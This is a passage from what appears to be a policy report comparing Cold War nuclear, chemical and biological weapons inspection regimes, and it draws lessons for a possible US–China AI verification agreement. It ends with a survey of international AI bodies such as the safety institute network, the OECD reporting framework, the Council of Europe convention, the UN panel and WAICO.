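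Historians disagree about why Moscow accepted all this. By the 1970s the Americans could already count Soviet silos and bombers by satellite, so an inspector at a known base would certainly reveal less than in 1955. But satellites had been in use since 1960, and for most of that time they were a reason for both governments to do without inspectors.

Parity also helped. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A weak state has good reason to refuse inspection, since even an honest inspection may show an enemy that attacking would be safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built a general theory of arms control on this trade-off between verification and security. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and its leaders had less weakness to conceal. Yet they resisted intrusive inspection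 for well over a decade more, so parity alone cannot explain the change.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth favour an economic explanation. They argue that a stagnating economy and a very heavy military burden would have pushed almost any Soviet leader to wind down the arms race. The fall in oil prices in 1986 added to the strain. This explains well why Moscow wanted a treaty, and the Senate would have been very unlikely to approve one without inspections. It explains the timing less well, because the leaders of the early 1980s had much the same economy and still said no.

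The refusals ended soon after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In the summer of 1986, he let seismologists from a private American group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, although no treaty required it. That September, at a conference in Stockholm, his government agreed that other countries could inspect its military exercises and that it could not refuse. Matthew Evangelista attributes much of this to Gorbachev's openness to new ideas and to the Soviet and Western scientists he listened to. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 had also shown Gorbachev how much secrecy could harm his own government.

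Ronald Reagan's admirers prefer to credit American pressure, above all the new missiles that NATO began deploying in Europe in 1983. The missiles gave Moscow something to bargain for, but the Soviet delegation immediately responded to them by walking out of the talks.

The change of leader seems to be the main reason Moscow accepted inspectors when it did. The other pressures made the choice easier, and without them Gorbachev might have wanted a treaty less. Soviet resistance had begun to soften before he took power. A 1976 treaty allowed American observers at some large nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, though it did not enter into force until 1990.

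The Soviet reversal is mildly encouraging about the prospect of Beijing accepting AI inspections, because it shows that a government's position on inspection can reverse within two years. But American negotiators could not arrange the main cause of that reversal, which suggests that a similar change in Beijing would be hard to plan for.

### Washington retreats from inspections "anywhere"

In early 1987 American negotiators proposed a right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere in either country, not only the sites each side declared. That summer the Soviet side showed it was now ready to accept very intrusive inspection, and insisted on equal access to American plants and to bases in allied countries. This created a problem for the United States, and in August the Reagan administration dropped its proposal.

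Its public explanation was that the treaty had become simpler to verify. In July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, whereas earlier drafts had let each side keep 100. Under a complete ban, any missile found anywhere is proof of cheating, and nobody has to count the rest. The argument is sound, but a complete ban does not make hidden missiles easier to find.

American defence and intelligence officials had also begun to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at weapons laboratories and at private factories with secret contracts. The US Constitution limits searches of private property, so companies might have challenged the visits in court. West Germany, Italy and other allies with American missiles on their soil also had to agree. Given the timing, these worries probably mattered at least as much as the simpler treaty.

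The United States had demanded broader inspection rights than it was prepared to grant, and realised this only when the other side agreed to the demand. If the United States now demanded access to any Chinese data centre, China could test whether it was sincere by agreeing and asking to inspect data centres in California in return.

### New START and the end of inspections

Inspections between the superpowers became routine under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 and its successor, New START, which took effect in February 2011. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged full data on their forces twice a year. They also sent each other more than 25,000 notifications when they moved or changed weapons.

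Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only weapons out of service. At a Russian missile base, American inspectors received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each. They chose one missile, and the Russian crew opened its front section with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them. The inspectors could check the declared number without seeing what a warhead looked like, which makes this one of the clearest examples of managed access.

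New START was also reciprocal, both on paper and in practice. The treaty gave the two sides equal duties, and because their arsenals were of similar size, each learned about as much as the other and bore a similar burden. The bank-account and audit arrangements were far less reciprocal.

This balance did not protect the treaty from other disputes. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons, but it stopped supplying data, and the United States soon withheld its own. After that, each side had to rely on satellites and intelligence.

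The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control on Agenda* describes it as the last nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow. Three months later, Russia and China jointly called the United States irresponsible for not working on a replacement, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). Russia's complaint is weaker because Russia itself had ended the inspections.

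### China's refusal and the Shenzhen talks

China has never joined a treaty that limits its nuclear forces or lets rivals count them. President Trump has wanted three-way talks since 2019, but Beijing has repeatedly declined, mainly because its arsenal is much smaller. Kang puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports in French that a Chinese spokesman called the request to join "unreasonable and unrealistic". China proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which would require no inspections.

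A second reason is probably China's decades-long reliance on uncertainty about where its weapons are. An enemy that cannot find them all cannot be sure of destroying them all, so a small force may be enough to deter an attack. Inspections would weaken that protection, as they would have for Khrushchev. This argument should become weaker as the arsenal grows. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard to achieve*.

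On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting between leaders of their countries. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. Xi also suggested regular high-level exchanges and a mechanism for communicating in a crisis.

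The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition, that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. One omission is weak evidence that China has dropped the condition. According to Trump, China offered to stop its build-up if the United States gives up 2,000 warheads, which is the same condition with a specific number. He called such a cut "a hard thing".

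Even a dialogue may not last. American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Contact can also resume quietly, as it did in 2026 when American and Chinese officials met about American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing.

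China could make the same argument about AI, that the leader should accept limits first, since it trails the United States in computing power by roughly the same ratio as in warheads. It might also prefer not to let inspectors measure how far behind it is. But the case for secrecy is weaker, because a hidden data centre does not protect China from attack the way a hidden missile does. Chinese developers also seem closer to their American rivals in model capability than in the number of chips they own, so Beijing might find it easier to accept an exchange of test results than a count of its chips.

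## Chemical and biological weapons: the United States accepted one inspection regime and rejected the other

In April 1997 the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. In July 2001 the United States refused to support a draft inspection system for biological weapons, and the talks on it collapsed. In both fields, a factory that makes useful products could also make weapons. Comparing the two decisions helps explain why the United States treated the inspection systems differently.

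The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 banned germ weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that country or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request. The Soviet Union joined the BWC but secretly built a vast germ-weapons programme, as President Yeltsin partly admitted in 1992. That admission and the discovery of Iraq's programme persuaded many governments that the ban needed inspectors like those in the new chemical weapons treaty.

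### Routine inspection of chemical plants

The CWC bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they do. It also monitors civilian industry, using three lists of chemicals, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, along with chemicals that have few uses except in making weapons. Schedule 2 contains weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers weapons and ingredients that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics.

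The WTO notes that every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must file an initial declaration and then annual ones covering plants that handle these chemicals and plants that make many other organic chemicals. Suppose an American company makes 15 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that goes into some inks and is one step from mustard gas. The company reports the amount to the Commerce Department, which passes it on to the OPCW. The OPCW may then send inspectors for up to four days, with 48 hours' notice. They compare the company's records with its equipment, and may take samples to check that the plant isn't producing a Schedule 1 chemical.

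These visits are fairly friendly because the inspectors are checking a declaration and nobody has accused the company of anything. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, including visits to over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The treaty allows at most 20 inspections per country each year at plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. This limit spares countries with large chemical industries, such as the United States and China, a burden proportional to their size.

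### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) cover only declared plants, so the treaty also lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. At least one draft AI treaty has borrowed this idea. The CWC's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article requires the requesting government to explain its suspicion. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

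The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires that the accused government be told the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The government may propose a wider boundary around the site and argue about it for up to 72 hours after the inspectors reach that boundary. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and can check vehicles that leave, but they may not search people or private cars. They must get inside within 108 hours of entering the country. An accused government could therefore have five days between the notice and the search. That is probably too little time to remove every trace of a nerve-agent factory, but it might be plenty for a one-room germ laboratory.

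Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for a listed chemical or its breakdown products. It may also make the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random, or let only one inspector into a sensitive room.

Suppose a government accuses an American aerospace company of making nerve agent in a building where the company develops a secret coating for aircraft. The company covers the coating machines, and the inspectors wipe the floor and drains and test the samples with an instrument that shows only listed chemicals. If they still suspect a covered machine, the company might lift part of the cover or let one inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors could leave fairly confident that the building contained no nerve agent, while learning little about how the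 coating works.

A host that uses these protections to give less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way, and it may not use national security to hide a violation. The treaty gives it no right to refuse the inspection altogether.

### The Senate's conditions and the American law

The Clinton administration had postponed a Senate vote on the treaty in September 1996 because it expected to lose. Much of the argument was about whether anyone could detect cheating. In the Congressional Record (1996), supporters cited former President George H. W. Bush, whose administration had signed the treaty and who was convinced it could be effectively verified. General John Shalikashvili, the country's top military officer, conceded that no treaty is completely verifiable but still backed this one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*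 called the treaty unverifiable, unenforceable and a burden to business.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997). Its resolution noted the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance (U.S. Senate, 1997), so the senators who voted for the treaty knew that violations might go undetected.

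Many of the conditions limit what inspectors can take away and what the OPCW can do with it. If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the United States must withhold half its annual contribution until the OPCW waives the employee's immunity or the company is satisfied. American agencies must normally remove anything that could reveal their sources before giving the OPCW intelligence. The Senate also capped the annual contribution at $25 million, adjusted for inflation.

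In 1998, Congress added further limits in the law that put the treaty into effect, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors on nearly every visit. The inspectors may not look at research, pricing, sales or personnel data unless the treaty requires it. Samples may not leave the country for analysis, so foreign governments must trust results from laboratories in the United States.

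If the owner of a site refuses entry for a challenge inspection, the US government must obtain a criminal search warrant. A judge will grant one only if the evidence shows probable cause that someone has broken the law. The accusing government may therefore have to show an American court intelligence that it would prefer to keep secret.

The greatest departure from the treaty is what the U.S. Code labels the "national security exception", which lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accused Congress of weakening a regime that the United States had spent more than two decades building. The criticism is fair, because any other member could adopt the same exception and cite the American one. If China signed an AI inspection agreement and then passed a similar law,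 American officials would probably call it a breach.

### Why chemical manufacturers supported the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, lobbied for the CWC even though its own members would receive most of the inspectors. It did so partly because the CWC requires member countries to restrict trade with non-members. From April 2000, member countries could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Acts Online's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* reproduces the rule that a buyer outside the treaty must certify the final use of Schedule 3 chemicals and promise not to resell them.

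The drafters designed these restrictions to put pressure on states that kept chemical weapons. But by late 1996 enough countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. If the Senate had refused, the restrictions would have hit American companies. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a campaign bulletin on the Federation of American Scientists website, reports the association's estimate that $600 million a year in sales was at risk.

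That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, which the association's president, Fred Webber, put at $60 billion in a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*. So trade losses alone probably don't explain the industry's enthusiasm. Webber gave another reason in Senate testimony, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*. The industry at first shared many of the critics' worries about trade secrets, but it then helped write the inspection and record-keeping rules. It also tested them repeatedly in practice inspections, so by the time of the vote the companies knew roughly what an inspector would ask to see.

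Some businesses disagreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing nine days before the vote, lists Webber alongside Wayne Spears, who owned a manufacturing company in California. Smaller business owners complained at the hearing about the burden. But the National Federation of Independent Business, the main small-business lobby, said it did not oppose the treaty and expected no effect on its members. The Heritage Foundation raised the prospect of larger sales to countries such as Iran when discussing the manufacturers' support. If commercial interest motivated the manufacturers, the case is more useful as a precedent, because negotiators can build a commercial incentive into a treaty.

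### Why no government has requested a challenge inspection

No member of the CWC has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, though governments have often suspected violations. In the treaty's first years, for example, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. Under one of the Senate's conditions, a president with persuasive evidence of a violation that threatens American security must urgently seek a challenge inspection. The same condition lets the president decline to do so to protect intelligence sources, if he explains the decision to Congress.

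Protecting intelligence is probably a large part of the explanation. An accuser has to say where to look and why, which may reveal to the suspect how it was found out. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect used the five days to hide the evidence, the suspect will claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also face a request in return to inspect a site it would rather not open.

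Governments have also found less confrontational methods. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully addressed a range of shortcomings through steps such as informal clarification and technical help. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples there but did not ask it to search a site in Russia. In April of that year, the United States, Britain and France attacked Syrian chemical-weapons sites from the air and sea. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Their decision to attack suggests that three of the treaty's strongest supporters expected little from an inspection.

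The right to request a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but there is no good way to measure that. The OPCW did practise the procedure, and announced in 2001 that inspectors had completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States (OPCW), at about the time that Washington was rejecting inspections for biological weapons.

### The draft protocol for biological weapons

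Negotiations to add a compliance protocol to the BWC began in Geneva in 1995. By early 2001 the draft was 343 pages long, with many disputed words in brackets. That March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

Under his text, governments would have declared their biodefence work and certain other facilities, such as those that handled particularly dangerous germs. An international organisation would have chosen some declared sites at random for "transparency visits". It could also have asked a government to clarify a doubtful declaration, and investigated suspected violations on request. Supporters hoped that these measures together would make a government less sure that it could hide a programme, though they didn't expect a routine visit to uncover a weapon.

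Several governments had tried out such visits. In 1993 Canada and the Netherlands ran a trial inspection at a large vaccine factory, and Britain ran one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The organisers generally concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets. But most of these governments already favoured inspection, and the hosts had volunteered.

American drug companies had a less reassuring experience with inspections. After Yeltsin's admission, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, and in 1994 Russian officials toured Pfizer facilities in the United States. The Americans and British mainly wanted to see Russian military laboratories, but Russia never let them in, and the visits soon stopped. The main American drug industry association was willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits. Unlike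 the chemical makers, its members would not lose trade if the United States stayed out of the inspection regime.

### What the United States objected to

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced the rejection on 25 July 2001 in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said no change to the text could make it acceptable. In *United States Rejects Protocol*, Rissanen (2001) called this a double rejection because the United States rejected both the draft and further talks on such a protocol.

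Mahley's main objection was that visits would not detect weapons programmes. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so only a limited number of plants can make them, and those plants have recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant would therefore be suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands or tens of thousands, and said that it changed constantly. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of such sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

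He also feared that the draft would expose American biodefence work. The United States had described the largest programme of any participant, so it had the most to reveal. The draft let governments leave some facilities out of their declarations, and a cheat could hide banned work there. Closing that gap would have meant declaring everything, including research into the country's own weaknesses. Six weeks later, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The project supported his point about detection, and the report made his fear of exposure easier to understand. But the report also gave other governments a reason to want the visits.

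The remaining objection was that inspections could expose company secrets. A competitor can learn from a plant's capacity how large a market its owner expects, and even the layout of its equipment may be valuable. The protocol let companies cover such things, but Mahley argued that a company that covered too much would look guilty. A rival could then make a false accusation, which the company could refute only by revealing the secret.

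Visits can reveal too little about weapons and too much about everything else, because a guilty company cleans up before the visitors arrive while an honest one leaves its valuable equipment in place. The weaker part of the American argument is the standard it applied. Mahley mostly asked whether visits would find a weapons programme, while supporters asked whether they would make one riskier to run. James Leonard, who had negotiated the original BWC for the United States, applied the supporters' standard. At a congressional hearing that month (the State Department published the testimony in Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001), he accepted that the protocol was imperfect but argued that completing it would make the country safer.

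### What China, Russia and the Europeans wanted

*The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) gives the fullest account of the other governments' positions. Kenneth Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had a reason to spread the blame, but he cites the negotiating documents for many of his claims.

| Government | What it sought | What it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Wide declarations, random inspections to check them and a large inspectorate, as in the CWC | The more modest protocol that some American officials preferred |
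| Russia | Fixed definitions of banned activity, and quantities of germs that would count as legitimate | Investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and any use of evidence from defectors |
| China | An end to "discriminatory" export controls, and consultations before any investigation | Investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks |
| Iran | Binding international rules on exports, and a committee to promote aid to developing countries | Any protocol that did not settle the export question |
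| Pakistan | A right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds | A text without that right |

The obvious background to Russia's position on outbreaks was the 1979 release of anthrax from a secret Soviet weapons facility, which killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Although Yeltsin had admitted to weapons work there, Russian delegates still blamed the deaths on tainted meat. American officials suspected China of having a weapons programme, but Ward concedes that its positions were open to several interpretations. Pakistan's demand was close to the exception that Congress had already written for the American president on chemical weapons.

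Ward argues that the negotiations would have failed even without the American announcement, and that the United States became a "convenient scapegoat". The talks required consensus, and on 4 May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old bracketed draft. In Ward's view, the announcement spared other governments from explaining their own refusals.

The evidence from July is harder to fit into this account. In the two days before Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, treats the rejection of a text with such wide support as an American error. But delegates already expected the United States to refuse, and Brugger, in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short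 on Time*, had reported signs that it would before the session opened. A government could therefore endorse the text without much risk of being bound by it. The Acronym Institute reports that some diplomats suspected colleagues of doing so to "score cheap points".

The spring statements are probably the better guide to what China would have accepted, since it made them while the text still had some chance of being adopted. They suggest that China would have demanded weaker investigations and easier access to technology, but they don't show that it would have refused inspectors altogether. China ratified the CWC in April 1997 and, like Russia, has accepted routine inspections of its chemical plants. Ward's claim that failure was inevitable is a well-informed guess, because no government had to decide whether to ratify a finished protocol.

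### Why the answers differed

Nearly everything that helped the chemical weapons treaty win approval in Washington was missing in the biological case. Comparing the two decisions therefore cannot show how much each difference mattered, but it can rule out some simple explanations.

The change of president is the easiest factor to overrate. It probably explains the timing and bluntness of the refusal better than the refusal itself. George W. Bush took office six months before the rejection. The Clinton administration had kept the talks going, but it had shared many of the doubts about verification, and its agencies had fought for five years over how far to copy the CWC. Mahley, who had also represented the United States under Clinton, said his objections dated from 1995. A President Gore would probably have gone on negotiating, but he would then have needed the Senate to approve a protocol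 that the drug companies disliked.

Poor detection was a better reason to refuse, but European governments understood the biology equally well and still wanted the protocol. The Senate had also accepted the CWC despite the intelligence agencies' low confidence that they could detect violations. The importance of poor detection therefore depended on what each side would gain or expose. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile, so the CWC required other countries to do what the United States was already doing and revealed few secrets it still needed to keep. The United States had no biological weapons to give up, but it had a growing biodefence programme to protect. Britain had an important biodefence laboratory, but no European government had as much to expose.

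Industry had more influence in Washington than in Europe. European drug companies also had reservations about random visits, but their governments pressed for the visits anyway. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, so an industry with Senate allies from enough states can come close to vetoing one. Chemical makers' support for the chemical weapons treaty gave senators an answer to the complaint that inspections would hurt business. Supporters of the biological weapons protocol would have had no such answer, because the drug companies opposed it.

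The difference in how well inspectors could detect violations was probably the most important, because it partly caused the other problems. Inspectors can confirm that a chemical plant is not making weapons without learning much about its products. A convincing biological inspection would have to examine research and production methods, where both the companies and the Pentagon had secrets to protect. Better detection would have made some of that exposure worth accepting.

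Frontier AI resembles chemistry in some respects and biology in others. A very large training run needs a data centre that outsiders can find, which makes a system of declarations and routine visits plausible. But anyone who copies the finished model can run it on far less equipment at undeclared sites, so declarations would work better for training than for later use. The chemical case also suggests a way to win over developers. If members of an AI regime restricted sales of chips or model access to non-members, companies whose suppliers and customers were mostly inside the regime would have a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Companies might also accept inspections more readily if they had helped to write and test the rules.

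### Talks since 2023 and Trump's AI proposal

In December 2022 the members of the BWC set up a working group to strengthen it, including on compliance and verification. The group began work in 2023 and came close in December 2024 to agreeing on two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to promote cooperation, but the members did not reach consensus. Neither body would have carried out inspections. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, reports that the convention still had no independent inspectorate on 1 November 2026.

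In September 2025, President Trump proposed another method, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. malone.news' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a supportive essay in a personal newsletter, claims that the State Department has since described specific uses at meetings in Geneva. It also predicts that the proposal will be a centrepiece of the convention's 2026 review conference, but a personal newsletter is weak evidence of a government's plans.

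The administration appears to have too few people to develop such a system. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says that about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity in the White House at the end of Biden's term. Under Trump, at times nobody has worked on it full time. Officials have recently paid more attention to biosecurity because they worry that AI could help someone make a pathogen.

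The newsletter describes software that would search published gene sequences, scientific papers, equipment purchases and DNA orders for signs of a weapons programme. Such a tool could weaken one of Mahley's objections by picking out a few suspicious sites among tens of thousands. But a government with a secret programme would try to keep it out of those records, and someone would still have to visit a suspicious site to learn what was happening there. Members would also have to agree on who ran the software and which data it could search. If it relied on public and commercial data, the United States could run it alone and learn about other countries without opening American laboratories to inspection.

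## International AI bodies: who has joined and what members must disclose

No international AI body is known to require the United States or China to disclose non-public information about its developers. Governments have created at least half a dozen such bodies and agreements since 2023, but the two countries seldom belong to the same one. The United States works mostly with its allies, and China mostly with developing countries. The most technical of these groups has jointly tested AI models, but apparently only ones already available to outsiders.

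### The institute network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which took the chair. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests models and works on better ways to test them. China is not a member, but in early 2025 it formed a loose counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

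For the network's first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They measured its academic knowledge, its skill in several languages, and how often it invented facts instead of relying on a text it was given. They learned most about their own methods, because small differences in how each team set up a test changed the scores. Two governments that exchanged results without agreeing on such details might conclude that one model was safer than another only because their testers had asked the questions differently.

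The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, in ten languages including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, on two models whose weights were already public. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to break its rules. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The software that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so a government could not safely rely on it alone.

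In July 2025 the members moved on to testing whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They used published test tasks and both open and closed models, and focused on how to run such tests rather than on what the models could do. The network's account of the exercise lists nine participants, not including the United States.

These exercises involve shared methods and joint tests, the third of the five levels of disclosure, but they leave out the most sensitive part of that level. A partner government that takes part in a joint test of a downloadable model learns nothing about the developer that it could not have found out alone.

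Governments have tested unreleased models together, but outside the network's exercises. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. On one set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Both companies gave access voluntarily. The arrangement was lopsided, since both models were American and Britain's leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

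In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The US Commerce Department had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, dropping the word "safety". It also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The network's new name describes its joint exercises fairly well, and it probably made membership easier for the Trump administration to defend.

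### Company reports through the OECD

The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies instead ask companies to report on themselves. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to go with it. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their models from theft and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

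Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that filed the first 20 reports, which appeared in April 2025. China is not in the G7, but the framework is open to companies outside the group.

The reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but the OECD does not verify the answers. A developer can explain how it tests its models for dangerous biological knowledge without giving the results. Since everything in a report is for publication, a company has no reason to include anything a rival could use. The G7 governments report nothing under the framework.

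Older international texts on AI are also voluntary. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD's 2019 recommendation, the G20 principles based on it, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as political commitments without legal force. UNESCO's text has the widest backing, from 193 countries, but UNESCO adopted it when the United States was not a member.

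### The Council of Europe convention and its exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drafted the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the Biden administration signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed. China took no part in the drafting and has not signed.

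Golpayegani and colleagues report that 18 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by March 2026, but none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. President Trump is very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve it.

Even if it were in force, the convention would reveal little about frontier AI. It covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence, and a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The article also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention would therefore not normally cover an unreleased model in a Californian laboratory.

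Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The United States reportedly pushed for this flexibility during the negotiations.

Each party must report on what it has done to carry out the convention, with the first report due within two years of joining. A government could meet that duty by describing its laws. The parties also exchange useful information "as appropriate", so each decides what to send.

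### The UN's scientific panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two AI bodies. One is a panel of 40 scientists who serve in a personal capacity and summarise published research on AI's risks and benefits, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for climate science. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that was held in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to be held in New York in 2027.

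In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. China and many American allies voted in favour. The 40 members include two Chinese and, despite the US vote against the appointments, two Americans.

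Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can demand information from a government or a company, and both must keep to non-military matters. The panel can report that a model has a dangerous ability only after someone has published the evidence. The Dialogue is at the first level of disclosure, and its main product is a summary by its co-chairs. The American complaint of overreach is therefore hard to reconcile with the panel's powers. It makes more sense as a fear that the panel will make it easier to create a regulator later.

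### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi Jinping promoted the idea at an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, where he said the body could set rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, as well as ten African and 12 Asian countries. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) names eight more that signed at the end of that month, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe convention, so a country can sign both agreements.

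By November the number of founding members had reached 38. Reports of the signings do not list the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU member. Washington's general opposition to international AI governance explains its absence. The Europeans may dislike joining a body that China hosts and Russia helped found, but neither the EU nor Britain appears to have given a detailed public reason for staying out.

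Governments that joined have described the organisation's work. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* lists its main functions as bringing technical standards closer together, making AI products work together and encouraging open-source development. Members will be able to coordinate their national AI strategies and run joint research, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The work is limited to civil purposes, according to a Kazakh government summary reported in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

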